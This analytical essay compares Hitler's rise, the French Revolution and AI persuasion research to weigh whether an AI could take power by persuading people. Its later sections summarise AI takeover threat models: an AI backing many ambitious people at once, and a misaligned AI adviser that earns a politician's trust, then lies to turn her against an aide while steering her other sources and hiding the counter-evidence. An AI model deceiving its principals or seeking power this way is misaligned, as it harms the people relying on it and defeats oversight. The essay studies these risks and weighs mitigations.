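The Nazi party was in trouble by the end of 1932. It was short of money, and in November it had lost two million votes and 34 seats. HistoryNet notes that even heavier losses followed in state and local elections. On 8 December Gregor Strasser, who ran the party's organisation, resigned after opposing Hitler's refusal to join any government he did not lead. Turner cites newspapers from New Year's Day 1933, including the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, which declared the Nazi assault on the democratic state defeated. A writer in the *Berliner Tageblatt* imagined telling his grandchildren about a man everyone used to talk about, whose first name he thought might have been Adalbert.

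Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933. Gordon Craig describes how in his review of Turner's book for The New York Review of Books. Schleicher had replaced Franz von Papen as chancellor in early December, and Papen wanted revenge. On 4 January Papen met Hitler at a banker's house in Cologne, and they agreed to replace Schleicher with a government of Nazis and conservatives, but not on who would lead it. Papen nevertheless told Hindenburg that Hitler had stopped demanding the chancellorship, and Hindenburg, who disliked Hitler, let Papen continue the talks in secret.

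Schleicher expected to lose a confidence vote when the Reichstag reconvened at the end of January, unless Hindenburg dissolved it first. On 23 January he learned that Hindenburg was unwilling, and on the 28th he resigned. Papen won over Hindenburg's son and chief of staff, as well as Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the Nationalists. He got Hindenburg's consent by letting him believe that Hitler would govern through parliament and need no emergency decrees. A rumour on 29 January that the army was about to stage a coup helped Papen hurry everyone into agreement.

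The conservatives had offices but few voters. When Papen was chancellor, the Reichstag had passed a vote of no confidence in him by 512 to 42. Hitler could bring them a third of the electorate, and they thought they could control him. Only three members of the new cabinet were Nazis: Hitler, Wilhelm Frick as interior minister and Hermann Göring. Papen became vice-chancellor. When a fellow conservative warned him about Hitler, Papen answered that within two months they would have "pushed Hitler so far into a corner that he'll squeal."

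Papen had counted the seats in the cabinet and paid too little attention to which offices the Nazis held. Göring also took charge of the interior ministry of Prussia, the state that covered about three-fifths of Germany, and so controlled most of the country's police. Within weeks he enrolled tens of thousands of storm troopers and other nationalists as auxiliary policemen. Papen himself had prepared the way for this in July 1932, when he removed Prussia's elected government and put the state under national control.

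Turner argues that this outcome was far from inevitable. Schleicher could have set up a military dictatorship or asked for a longer parliamentary recess, which might have kept him in office until the spring, when the economy could have improved further. Turner believes Schleicher lacked the desire for power that either course required. *A Dramatic Example of the Role of Contingency and the Individual in History* (2021) quotes Turner attributing Hitler's opportunity to the "political blindness and blunders of others."

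Turner accepts that the republic was probably doomed by the early 1930s, according to David Frum's review in the Washington Examiner, *Hitler Could Have Been Stopped*. In his view, the depression and the deadlock made some kind of authoritarian government likely, and the choices of January 1933 determined that it would be Hitler's. Craig doubts Turner's further claim that a military regime would have spared Europe a world war, since the generals also wanted to undo the Treaty of Versailles. This objection doesn't affect Turner's account of how Hitler gained power. Lindenfeld (1999), in *Causality, Chaos Theory, and the End of the Weimar Republic*, responds to Turner by trying to combine structural causes with individual choices in one theory.

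Other countries offer some evidence that such choices matter. In October 1922 the king of Italy made Benito Mussolini prime minister when the Fascists held just 35 of 535 seats in parliament. In Belgium in 1937, the established parties all backed the prime minister in a by-election against the far-right leader Léon Degrelle. Degrelle lost by about four to one, and his movement declined. But Belgium's crisis was much milder than Germany's, which made Degrelle easier to exclude.

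### From chancellor to dictator

Hitler immediately asked for new elections, and Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag for him, which he had refused to do for Schleicher. On 27 February, six days before the vote, a fire gutted the Reichstag building. The police arrested a Dutch communist inside, and the government announced that a Communist uprising had begun. The next day the conservative ministers who were supposed to restrain Hitler approved a decree, and Hindenburg signed it. The decree suspended freedom of speech, the press and assembly, and the privacy of letters and telephone calls. It also let the police hold people indefinitely without trial and let the national government take over the powers of the states.

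In the March election, the Nazis and their Nationalist allies together won a narrow majority. Hitler then proposed the Enabling Act, which would let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that violated the constitution. Passing it required two-thirds of the deputies to attend and two-thirds of those present to vote in favour, according to EBSCO's *Enabling Act of 1933*.

The government used threats and promises to pass the Enabling Act. It kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats out of the chamber, according to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Spectators cheer as Hitler leaves for the Reichstag*, and sent in men from the SS, another Nazi paramilitary force, to intimidate the rest. To stop a boycott, the Reichstag changed its rules so that deputies who stayed away without an excuse counted as present. Hitler promised the Centre, the main Catholic party, that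 he would respect the integrity of the Catholic Church, according to German History in Documents and Images. The Deutschlandmuseum's *The Enabling Act abolishes the separation of powers* adds that he vouched for the safety of wavering deputies, which must also have reminded them that they were in danger.

On 23 March the act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats against. Even if all 647 deputies had attended and every absentee had voted no, the 444 votes would have been 68.6% of the total, just over the two-thirds required. The government therefore did not need to keep its opponents out, but it did need the support of the Catholic parties. The Centre and its smaller Bavarian counterpart supplied 91 of the votes in favour. Had they voted no, the government would have had 353 of the 538 votes cast, six short of two-thirds. The Catholic deputies could have stopped the act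 that day, although a government with the police and the SA at its disposal might well have gone ahead without it.

The act was to last four years, would lapse if another government replaced the existing one, and left the president's powers untouched, but nobody enforced these limits. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act* notes that German judges did not challenge the law because they regarded Hitler's government as legitimate and themselves as its servants.

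The other parties disappeared within four months. Storm troopers occupied the trade union offices on 2 May, and the government banned the Social Democrats on 22 June. Hugenberg's Nationalists dissolved their party a few days later, and the Centre followed in early July. On 14 July a new law made the Nazis the only legal party. Papen was still vice-chancellor, but the cabinet's conservative majority no longer had any organised force behind it.

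Hitler's most dangerous rivals were now the army and the SA, which had grown to several million men. The SA's leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to absorb the army, but Hitler sided with the generals. Between 30 June and 2 July 1934 the SS and police killed at least 85 people, including Röhm and much of the SA leadership. They also killed Schleicher, Strasser and Gustav von Kahr, one of the three officials who had broken their promise to Hitler in 1923. Papen survived under house arrest, but two of his close associates were shot dead. The army had supplied weapons and transport for the purge, and its leaders accepted the murder of Schleicher, a former chancellor and one of their own generals. The cabinet then passed a law declaring the killings legal.

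Until President Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934, he could lawfully have dismissed Hitler, as he had dismissed earlier chancellors. The day before his death, the cabinet passed a law merging the presidency with the chancellorship, although the Enabling Act protected the president's powers. Soldiers then swore an oath of obedience to Hitler by name. With no separate president, removing Hitler would have required a revolt, most plausibly by the army, so August 1934 is a better date for the takeover than January 1933.

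### How small was the group that took power?

The party Hitler joined in 1919 had about fifty members. By the time it entered government in 1933, it had 850,000 and was among the largest organisations in Germany, having doubled in size roughly once a year on average. Even at a low point in November 1932, it won 11.7 million votes. The case is therefore a weaker precedent for a small group seizing a state than Hitler's obscure beginnings suggest, because the group was no longer small when it took power.

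Hitler's rise counts against the idea that a group must be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over. In the November 1932 election, the Social Democrats and Communists together won about 13 million votes, more than the Nazis. They had their own paramilitary organisations, and the unions could call strikes. But the Communists treated the Social Democrats as a main enemy and would not act with them. Hitler never faced the left, the Catholics, the conservatives and the army all at once. He used the conservatives against the left, and later the army against his own paramilitary, the SA.

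Hitler also needed people who already held power to let him in. Without a majority, his voters could not force Hindenburg to appoint him, and fewer than a dozen people took part in the decisive talks. But Papen would have had little reason to bargain with Hitler without his mass following, most of which was still intact during the negotiations. After the appointment, so many people tried to join the party that it closed its membership rolls that spring, for fear that opportunists would swamp it.

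The online essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could repeat such a rise by backing several ambitious people at once and concentrating on those who made progress, though it concedes that most such people fail. Hitler's rise was slow and public, which gave the authorities many chances to stop it. Bavaria could have made him serve his full five-year prison sentence instead of releasing him early. The national government banned the SA in April 1932, but Papen lifted the ban two months later, hoping the Nazis would tolerate his cabinet.

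## How far persuasion can go: Hitler's speeches and today's AI models

Writers on AI also cite Hitler as evidence about persuasion. They argue that if one man could talk his way from a beer hall to a dictatorship, an AI that was better with words might do at least as well. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar argument in an online exchange with the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist. Nostalgebraist could imagine an AI matching L. Ron Hubbard, the founder of Scientology, but not a "super-Hubbard" who won over people not inclined to join a cult.

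Alexander first answered that the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that human persuasion has already reached its limit. He suggested that Socrates might have thought nothing could get colder than about 40 degrees Fahrenheit, since Athens rarely did. Physicists later found that there is a lowest temperature, but they had experiments and a theory to support it. Nobody has comparable experiments or theory for persuasion, so Alexander assumes that the most persuasive person so far has not reached the limit.

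Alexander's second answer was that some people have done much better than Hubbard, but they are no longer called cult leaders. He put Hitler a level above Hubbard, because Hitler joined a party of 55 people and ended up ruling Germany. He put Muhammad above Hitler, purely as a founder of movements. Muhammad began by converting his family and friends, and he ruled Arabia by the time he died. Alexander concluded that "the level above Mohammed is the one we should be worried about."

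He is right that a record is not a limit, but a record doesn't show how far away the limit is. The coldest day in Athens was hundreds of degrees above absolute zero, whereas good human players of noughts and crosses already play perfectly, so a cleverer opponent can only draw with them. The most persuasive humans could be far from the limit, as in the first example, or close to it, as in the second.

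The ranking is also flawed because it measures what each man ended up ruling, and persuasion was only part of how he got there. Muhammad preached in Mecca for about twelve years and won a fairly small following. In 622 he moved to Medina, where feuding clans wanted an outsider to settle their disputes. Many of the Arabian tribes joined him only after he had won battles and Mecca had surrendered. When he died in 632, some of them broke away, and his successor, Abu Bakr, went to war to bring them back. The details are uncertain because the earliest surviving biographies date from more than a century later, but on this account much of his power came from alliances and armies. The conquests outside Arabia, which Alexander also counts, came after Muhammad's death.

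Alexander cites Hitler as an example of extraordinary persuasion, arguing that racism and discontent have existed everywhere but there has been only one Hitler. That would also be true if the circumstances were rare rather than his skill. Germany had plenty of nationalist agitators in 1919, and Hitler had campaigned for years with little success before the economy collapsed. Better evidence would be whether people who heard him speak were more likely to vote for him.

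### Did the speeches win votes?

The authorities thought Hitler's speeches were dangerous. Bavaria banned him from speaking in public in March 1925 and lifted the ban two years later. Prussia kept its ban until November 1928. Fewer people came to Nazi meetings while the bans were in force, and the party's vote rose sharply after they ended. But the depression began at about the same time, so the national figures can't separate the effect of his speeches from that of the depression.

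Selb and Munzert (2018), in *Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects*, compared changes in the Nazi vote between places Hitler visited and places he didn't. They collected the dates and locations of 455 public appearances by Hitler between March 1927 and March 1933, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million. Their comparison covered about 1,000 counties and cities, and they counted a county as visited if its main town was within ten kilometres of a speech.

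Hitler favoured places with many voters, and these tended to be cities, where the Nazis did worse, so simply comparing visited and unvisited counties would be misleading. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each county was to get a visit, using its number of voters, its earlier Nazi vote, the strength of the local party, how close the party was to gaining or losing a seat there, and the distance to an airfield. They also took account of earlier visits by Hitler and of speeches by Joseph Goebbels, the party's second most important speaker. They then paired each visited county with an unvisited one that had been about equally likely to get a visit. They left out the immediate neighbours of visited counties, since people there might have gone to the speech too.

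The effect of a visit is the difference between the two changes. If the Nazi share rose by 13 percentage points in the visited counties and by 12 in their partners, the estimate is one point. The table gives the results as shares of all eligible voters.

| Election | Matched pairs | Estimated effect on the Nazi share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 75 | +0.4 points | −2.0 to +2.8 |
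| April 1932, presidential runoff | 26 | +1.2 points | +0.2 to +2.2 |
| July 1932 | 160 | −2.3 points | −4.1 to −0.5 |
| November 1932 | 84 | +0.2 points | −0.6 to +1.0 |
| March 1933 | 36 | +0.5 points | −0.9 to +1.9 |

Only the runoff shows a clear gain. President Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and hardly campaigned himself. Hitler campaigned by plane for the first time and made 21 appearances across the country. The visited counties in the data had very roughly four million eligible voters, so a gain of 1.2 points would be about 50,000 votes. Hitler gained more than two million votes between the two rounds and still lost by about six million.

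The negative result for July 1932 is odd, because the Nazis made their largest gains in that period. The speeches are unlikely to have driven voters away. More likely, the paired counties still differed in some way, or people in the unvisited counties had also been exposed to the speeches. Between September 1930 and July 1932, Hitler appeared within 50 kilometres of the main town of about 86% of counties. If his speeches had raised the Nazi vote everywhere, through newspaper reports or people who travelled to hear him, a comparison between counties would miss the effect. Selb and Munzert think such spillover was limited, since most of the press was local, the party's national newspaper sold few copies, and the radio was hostile.

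They also tested different distances for the 1930 election, using smaller areas. Within five kilometres of a speech, the estimated gain was 2.4 points, though the margin of error included zero. The estimate shrank to one point at ten kilometres and disappeared beyond that. So Hitler may have won some votes near where he spoke, but even a 2.4-point gain is small compared with the 13-point national rise in the Nazi share of eligible voters between 1928 and 1930.

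One of the clearer effects of Hitler's visits was lower turnout, which may have had little to do with what he said. In 1930 turnout fell by 2.4 percentage points in the counties he visited relative to the counties they were paired with, and the Communists seem to have lost the most from it. Selb and Munzert suspect that violence around the events kept Communist voters at home.

Their estimates measure only what Hitler's speeches added to everything else the party was doing. An earlier study by Dieter Ohr, which they discuss, found that the Nazi vote in Hesse rose more in places where the party had held events. Hitler had not spoken in any of the communities for which Ohr had records of campaigning between 1930 and 1932. Ordinary local meetings may therefore have won votes that people later credited to Hitler's oratory, although the party may have held more meetings where it expected to do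 well.

### Who controlled the radio

The German state controlled radio and kept Hitler almost entirely off the air until January 1933. From 1929, radio carried political news that favoured the government. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues tested whether this affected the Nazi vote by estimating signal strength in each area and comparing results where reception was better and worse.

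Before Hitler became chancellor, Nazi support grew more slowly where people could listen to the radio. Once he took office, the stations began to broadcast for him, and radio access helped the Nazis in the five weeks before the March 1933 election. The police were also arresting his opponents in those weeks, but they did so in areas with poor reception too, so the arrests can't easily explain the difference.

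Hitler was no better a speaker in February 1933 than in December 1932, but the government had changed, and the new one decided what went on the air. Someone who controls a broadcaster can repeat a message every day to people who would never attend a rally, and can keep opponents from answering. Hitler's rallies drew about 15,000 people on average, many of whom presumably agreed with him already, and his opponents could hold their own meeting the following night. The 1932 runoff also fits this explanation, because it was the shortest and most one-sided of the campaigns.

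Even when the Nazis controlled the radio and faced no competition, their propaganda worked best on people who were already inclined to believe it. Adena and colleagues found that anti-Jewish broadcasts under the dictatorship encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities, mainly in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been weak, the broadcasts had the opposite effect.

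Hitler gained control of German radio by becoming chancellor, so radio helps explain how he tightened his hold on Germany but not how he reached office. An AI model that millions of people already consult would have something like its own channel from the start. But each model's owner could change it, and no model would have a monopoly as long as people could also consult models from other companies.

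### Followers who counted for more than a vote

Hitler gained far more than one vote when he privately won over Goebbels, a talented opponent within his own party. In February 1926 Goebbels belonged to a wing of the party that disagreed with Hitler about its programme, and he wrote in his diary that a speech by Hitler had dismayed him. That April, Hitler invited him to Munich, flattered him and lent him his car. Goebbels came over to Hitler's side, and by the end of the year he was running the party in Berlin. He became a second national campaigner for Hitler. Selb and Munzert count 200 public speeches by Goebbels in the period they study, 110 of them in Berlin.

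Kurt Lüdecke, the early follower who recorded Hitler's remarks about entering parliament, compared hearing him speak in 1922 to a religious conversion. He went on to raise money for the party abroad, though his devotion didn't last. Many other party members traced their decision to join to a speech. These accounts come only from people who joined, and some of them wrote under the dictatorship, when they had reason to praise Hitler.

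Selb and Munzert accept that the speeches may have brought in money and members or made the party look energetic. The surviving samples of membership files are too small to show whether people joined just after a visit. Between elections, the party grew no faster in places Hitler visited than elsewhere. This is some evidence against a large effect on recruitment, but it doesn't show whether a few of the new members were unusually useful.

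Hitler was much less successful with President Hindenburg, whose consent he most needed. Hindenburg met him in August 1932 and refused to make him chancellor. Papen later changed Hindenburg's mind. Hitler had won Papen over with a deal that suited them both, which required far less than superhuman charisma.

### Experiments with AI models

Researchers can measure the persuasiveness of AI models much more directly than that of Hitler's speeches, because they can randomly assign people to talk to a model. The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published in Science in 2025. Its three experiments involved 76,977 people in Britain and used 19 language models to argue for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared the ratings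 of people who had heard the argument with those of people who had not.

A conversation with an AI model moved opinions about 40% to 50% more than a short message written by the same model, or roughly ten points instead of seven. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained, so an initial shift of ten points would have shrunk to about four.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested what makes a model more persuasive. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point on average, though many people had expected it to be the main danger. Models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims. The most persuasive combination of methods shifted opinions by about 16 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at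 the start. But about 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, and methods that made a model more persuasive generally also made it less accurate.

Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model on thousands of conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, and used it to choose another model's replies. With this help, a small model that anyone can download persuaded people about as well as a much larger commercial one. This more or less answers a common doubt, raised by a sceptic in an online discussion, that developers cannot train models to be more persuasive because they have no scalable way to measure how persuasive a reply is.

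The 2025 experiments did not settle whether AI models can persuade people better than skilled humans can. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. This supports Alexander's view that the best human persuaders are not at the limit of persuasion, at least for this kind of conversation. It doesn't show that an AI can outdo Hitler or Muhammad, who did not gain their followers by winning debates with strangers.

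An AI can shift opinions for longer when the evidence supports its position. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Most still believed in the theory to some degree.

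These effects fall short of obedience. Someone who agrees ten points more strongly with a housing policy has given up nothing and can change back the next day. A donor gives up some money, but only once. A would-be ruler needs people who will follow orders repeatedly, take risks, and keep going while their friends and families tell them to stop. The SA gave its members uniforms, comrades and often meals and a bed, and those ties helped keep them obedient between speeches. No experiment has tested whether an AI could create similar ties, and an ethical one would be hard to design.

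The experimental setting also favoured the persuader. The researchers paid people to take part, so the models didn't have to compete for their attention, and nobody argued the other side. Hitler's best result came in a campaign with somewhat similar conditions. In an ordinary election campaign, both parties could use equally good models, and much of the effect might cancel out. A small net shift could still decide a close election, but only if one side had better models or more of the voters' time.

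### Reasons to doubt superhuman persuasion

Some people doubt that anyone can take political persuasion very far as a skill. One of them argued in an online discussion that famous politicians usually rise to power once or twice, in one country, and that nobody has done it repeatedly in different political environments. If Hitler had a general ability to make people follow him, it should also have worked in 1923 or 1928, when he failed to win power. On this view, people mistake a good fit between a politician and the circumstances for genius.

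This is a reasonable objection to treating Hitler as a measure of talent, but even a talented dictator would be unlikely to repeat his success elsewhere, because a person has only one career and he would have no reason to give up his country and start again in another. An AI could try in many places at once and learn from the failures, so it might not need a method that works everywhere. If the sceptic is right, each attempt would probably have a low chance of success. People would also notice some of the failures.

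The same sceptic argued that there is less room to improve at persuasion than at chess or mathematics, because politics is noisy and listeners resist when they think someone is manipulating them. Another participant agreed about crowds but not about individuals. A speech has to use the same words for everyone, they argued, whereas an AI could learn what each listener wants to hear. This is plausible, although the finding about tailored arguments counts against it, at least for short conversations with a stranger. A model that had talked with someone for years might have much more information to draw on.

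In the discussion under *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, a commenter gave an evolutionary reason for doubt. People have always competed to influence one another, so evolution has probably made them good at influencing others and at resisting influence. It didn't select for the ability to prove theorems, so AI should overtake people in mathematics long before it does so in persuasion. The commenter wasn't sure about this, since language models already wrote persuasive arguments. The June 2026 results suggest that AI didn't take very long to overtake people at persuasion in structured conversation.

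The essay began as a reply to a friend who thinks society would adapt. The friend compared power to an efficient market, where rivals are already pursuing any easy way to gain it. People who see a new trick working become suspicious and push back, whereas a computer with a security flaw stays open to attack until someone fixes it. Something like this may already be happening with AI. Another online commenter noted that many internet users have learned to recognise AI-written text and now ignore it.

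*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* answers that this market has failed before, when capable and ruthless people took advantage of a crisis. It also argues that an AI would not have to persuade the public, because the heads of a few AI companies could give it far more power than millions of ordinary supporters could. January 1933 supports the idea that a handful of people can matter more than a crowd. But the essay is too quick to treat "AI psychosis", in which people develop delusions in long conversations with a chatbot, as proof that an AI could summon a horde of helpers. Those people are probably more vulnerable than average, as the essay concedes, and sending someone into a delusion is very different from getting them to carry out a plan.

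### An adviser who is usually right

These doubts all concern a persuader whom people have some reason to resist. A 2026 essay, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, suggests that people should imagine an adviser whose advice has nearly always been good, rather than a salesman. It assumes an AI far more capable than today's that is trying to convince people of particular falsehoods.

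Its main example is a politician whose AI tries to turn her against a longtime human adviser. The AI has earned her trust. She once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Over a month, the AI tells her that the adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff mentions that the adviser has been absent a lot, a think tank criticises his record, and angry emails arrive from voters. Much of this comes from the same AI or from people who rely on it. When she asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI gives her the weakest arguments it can find. She may never suspect anything, because the AI's lie looks just like the true and surprising things it has told her before.

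A good record does little to protect against such a lie, just as good behaviour in tests does little to protect against a treacherous turn. Suppose she has checked 200 pieces of advice and all were correct. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way of estimating the chance of something that has not happened yet, puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 in 202. But the rule assumes that the next piece of advice is like the earlier ones, and an adviser with a hidden aim would lie only about the matter it cared about.

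People have used this method, with mixed results. Günter Guillaume moved from East to West Germany in 1956 as a spy, joined the Social Democrats, and rose by being competent and hard-working. By 1972 he was a personal aide to the chancellor, Willy Brandt. He passed on secrets, but there is little sign that he controlled what Brandt did. An adviser can have someone's trust on most subjects without being able to change their mind on the ones they care about. The police arrested Guillaume in April 1974, and Brandt resigned two weeks later, so the operation brought down a chancellor whose policy of better relations suited East Germany.

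The essay claims only that an AI could convince people of things that are somewhat strange but possible, not that one plus one is three. It answers the objection that governments will be slow to adopt AI by pointing to the United States, where Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026 that the Pentagon would add the Grok model to its networks alongside Google's. It also casts doubt on the idea that the truth will win out, citing how long tobacco executives kept claiming that smoking was safe. But the tobacco case is also evidence that the truth can win out, because scientists and regulators did eventually convince most of the public. That took decades, though, and a takeover might need much less time.

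An AI adviser becomes similar to the radio station when it has also influenced the politician's chief of staff, think tank and voters. Their agreement reassures her because they seem to be separate sources. The most useful protection would be a source the AI hasn't influenced. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests using several AIs with conflicting goals to check one another, keeping copies of the same AI from sharing a large memory, and having outside researchers publicise any lies they catch. It also warns that rival AIs might cooperate, or that an official who watched them disagree might just pick a favourite.

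It also predicts that people who insist on checking will lose to people who don't, because checking takes time and the AI is nearly always right. That is plausible for a company setting prices, or a campaign answering its opponent the same afternoon. But governments already accept delay where a mistake would be disastrous. In the United States, for example, no officer in a missile crew can launch a nuclear weapon alone, no matter how much the others trust him.

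## Organised minorities in a failing state: the French Revolution

Between 1789 and 1799, groups much smaller than the mass party Hitler had when he took office took over France's national government several times, sometimes in a day. The Revolution began after King Louis XVI, short of money, summoned a national assembly. He lost his throne in 1792 and was guillotined in January 1793. Later that year power passed from an elected Convention of 749 deputies to a committee of twelve. In November 1799 a general, Napoleon Bonaparte, pushed aside the politicians then in power.

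Writers on AI takeover discuss the French Revolution less often and in less detail than the conquistadors. The opening section of *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives Cortés, Pizarro and the Bolsheviks a paragraph each, and has a few lines on what Napoleon did with power. The next section includes the Jacobins, the Revolution's best-known political club, in a list of movements that targeted the army, the police and the newspapers. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* names Napoleon alongside Hitler and Lenin, but says in a footnote that Napoleon seems to have been more of an opportunist. The case deserves more attention because the people who started the Revolution had very little control over where it went.

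### Why the monarchy could not resist

By 1788 about half of the crown's spending went on debt payments. Louis's ministers wanted to tax the nobles and clergy more heavily. An assembly of notables refused to approve this in 1787, and the high court in Paris, whose judges were nobles, insisted that only the Estates-General could approve it, a national assembly of clergy, nobles and commoners that had not met since 1614. In August 1788 the treasury suspended some of its payments, and Louis agreed to call the Estates-General. Aristocrats defending their own privileges were therefore the first people to defy him successfully.

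In June 1789 the commoners' deputies declared themselves a National Assembly, and Louis XVI gathered some 20,000 troops around Paris. But many of the French Guards, the regiment that helped to police the city, would not act against the crowds. On 14 July some of them brought cannon to the Bastille, a royal fortress, and about a thousand Parisians captured it from a garrison of 114. Louis still had a large army on paper, but his commanders told him that they could not count on the other regiments either, and he sent the troops away.

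Hardly anyone expected the monarchy to fall, even though its bankruptcy and its quarrel with the nobles were public knowledge by the end of 1788. The economist Timur Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, draws on the historian Alexis de Tocqueville to show that Louis XVI thought the middle class was his strongest support. Riots were common, and the police tolerated them as long as the rioters limited the violence and stayed out of certain districts, so a crowd in the street didn't look like the start of a revolution. Kuran also counts Frederick the Great among the observers who did not foresee the revolution, but Frederick died in 1786, before the crisis was public.

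Kuran cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who observed that even very inefficient governments tend to survive if their ruling elites stay united. Louis's government might have survived its debts if the nobles had helped pay them.

### How the group in power shrank

For three years France was a constitutional monarchy. Louis tried to flee in June 1791, and a crowd in Varennes stopped him. In April 1792 France declared war on Austria, and Prussia sided with Austria. That summer the Prussian commander threatened to destroy Paris if anyone harmed the royal family, which convinced many Parisians that the king was working with the enemy.

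The table compares the number of people who acted at each of the next steps with the size of the population or body they acted for or against. Most of the numbers are estimates.

| Date | Event | People who took part | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 August 1792 | Rising that ended the king's rule | about 20,000 | about 28 million people in France |
| September 1792 | Election of the National Convention | about 500,000–600,000 voters | 4–5 million eligible men |
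| 2 June 1793 | Arrest of the Girondin leaders | up to 80,000, mostly onlookers | 749 deputies, of whom 29 were arrested |
| Winter 1793–94 | Peak of the Jacobin network | clubs in over 5,000 communes | about 41,000 communes |
| September 1793 to July 1794 | Rule by the Committee of Public Safety | 12 members, later 11 | 749 deputies |

The rising of August 1792 depended on organisation within Paris. The city had 48 sections, neighbourhood assemblies that also supplied the local battalions of the National Guard, a citizen militia. On the night of 9 August, delegates from the more radical sections went to the city hall and replaced the legal city government, the Commune, with their own. They summoned the officer in charge of defending the palace and removed him from command, and a crowd killed him. By the time the attack began, most of the guardsmen posted at the palace had left or changed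 sides. About 900 Swiss soldiers fought on, and some 600 died. The king had already taken refuge with the Legislative Assembly, which suspended him with fewer than 300 of its 745 deputies present.

The Assembly then called an election for the National Convention, in which almost every adult man could vote. Lumen Learning's *The National Convention* puts the turnout at 11.9% of the electorate and attributes it to fear and to abstention by opponents of a republic. Université populaire de Toulouse's *Le vote populaire* describes an electorate growing from perhaps 4 million towards 5 million, so about half a million men may have voted. Surf Wiki's *1792 French National Convention election* gives a turnout of 3.36 million, which can't be right if the other figures are roughly correct. It is almost exactly 12% of the whole French population, so someone may have applied the percentage to everyone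 instead of just the electorate.

Fear cannot fully explain the low turnout. In *Biting on the ballot*, the historian Malcolm Crook (2009) found that local elections in 1790 had often drawn a majority, but turnout was already poor by the summer of 1791. He points to disappointed hopes and religious divisions. Voters also faced many elections. According to a text from Université Paris 1, over a million elective posts were created in 1790 alone, and there were at least twenty calls to vote by 1799.

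The low turnout did not give the radicals control of the Convention. Voters chose the same sort of men as in 1791, according to Lumen Learning, and 258 of the 749 deputies had sat in one of the two earlier assemblies. The deputies divided into the Girondins, the more radical Montagnards, and a large uncommitted group called the Plain. The Girondins had supporters in many provincial cities, but the Montagnards had the backing of the Jacobin club and the Paris sections.

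The Jacobin club began in 1789 as a meeting of deputies and soon had branches across the country. The Paris club sent out printed speeches and instructions, and the branches sent back petitions, watched local officials and promoted candidates. In July 1791 nearly all the deputies in the club left to found a more moderate one. Most of the branches stayed with the Jacobins or soon came back to them, so Maximilien Robespierre and a handful of other deputies kept the network that their better-known colleagues had helped to build.

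In the spring of 1793, with the war going badly and bread expensive, the Girondins tried to investigate the radical leaders of the sections. On 31 May a committee of section delegates called out the National Guard to demand the Girondins' arrest. The Convention held out that day, but on 2 June the Guard came back and surrounded the building with cannon. When the deputies tried to walk out together, the commander, François Hanriot, ordered his gunners to their guns. The deputies went back inside and voted to arrest 29 of their colleagues. Contemporary estimates of the crowd run to 80,000, but many of the guardsmen apparently didn't know why they were there. The organisers only needed them to turn out when called and block the deputies' way out.

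Lyon, Marseille, Bordeaux and other cities rebelled. Université populaire de Toulouse notes that the Convention responded politically, with a popular vote on a new constitution. About 1.8 million men voted for it, at least three times the number who had elected the Convention. The Convention then put the constitution aside until the war was over.

From September 1793, the twelve deputies on the Committee of Public Safety in effect ran France. They directed the war, sent representatives to the armies and provinces, and used the Jacobin clubs to enforce their orders. Courts passed about 17,000 death sentences in seventeen months. Yet the committee's legal position was weak, because its powers lapsed unless the Convention renewed them each month, and the Convention could replace its members at any time.

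### A crowd of a hundred

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, by the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978), helps to explain why people who had obeyed a king for decades abandoned him so quickly. In its model, each person acts once enough others have acted that joining starts to look worth the risk. The number or share of others he needs is his threshold.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. One person's threshold is 0, another's is 1, another's is 2, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

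If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the same man breaks a window, but nobody joins him because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to act. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter suggests that a newspaper would describe the first crowd as a mob of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens.

The general rule is short. Let F(r) be the share of people whose thresholds are no higher than r. If r is the share who have joined by time t, the share at the next step is

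r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F stays one person ahead until everybody has joined. In the altered crowd, it stops at one.

Kuran built a related model for revolutions, in which people's public opinion of the government can differ from their private one. People lose some self-respect by hiding their opinion, but they can suffer much more by openly supporting the weaker side. As the opposition seems to grow, joining it becomes safer. In one of his examples, nobody openly opposes the government, and nobody will as long as they expect the opposition to have less than 20% support. If something convinces them that it has more, people keep switching until everyone supports the opposition.

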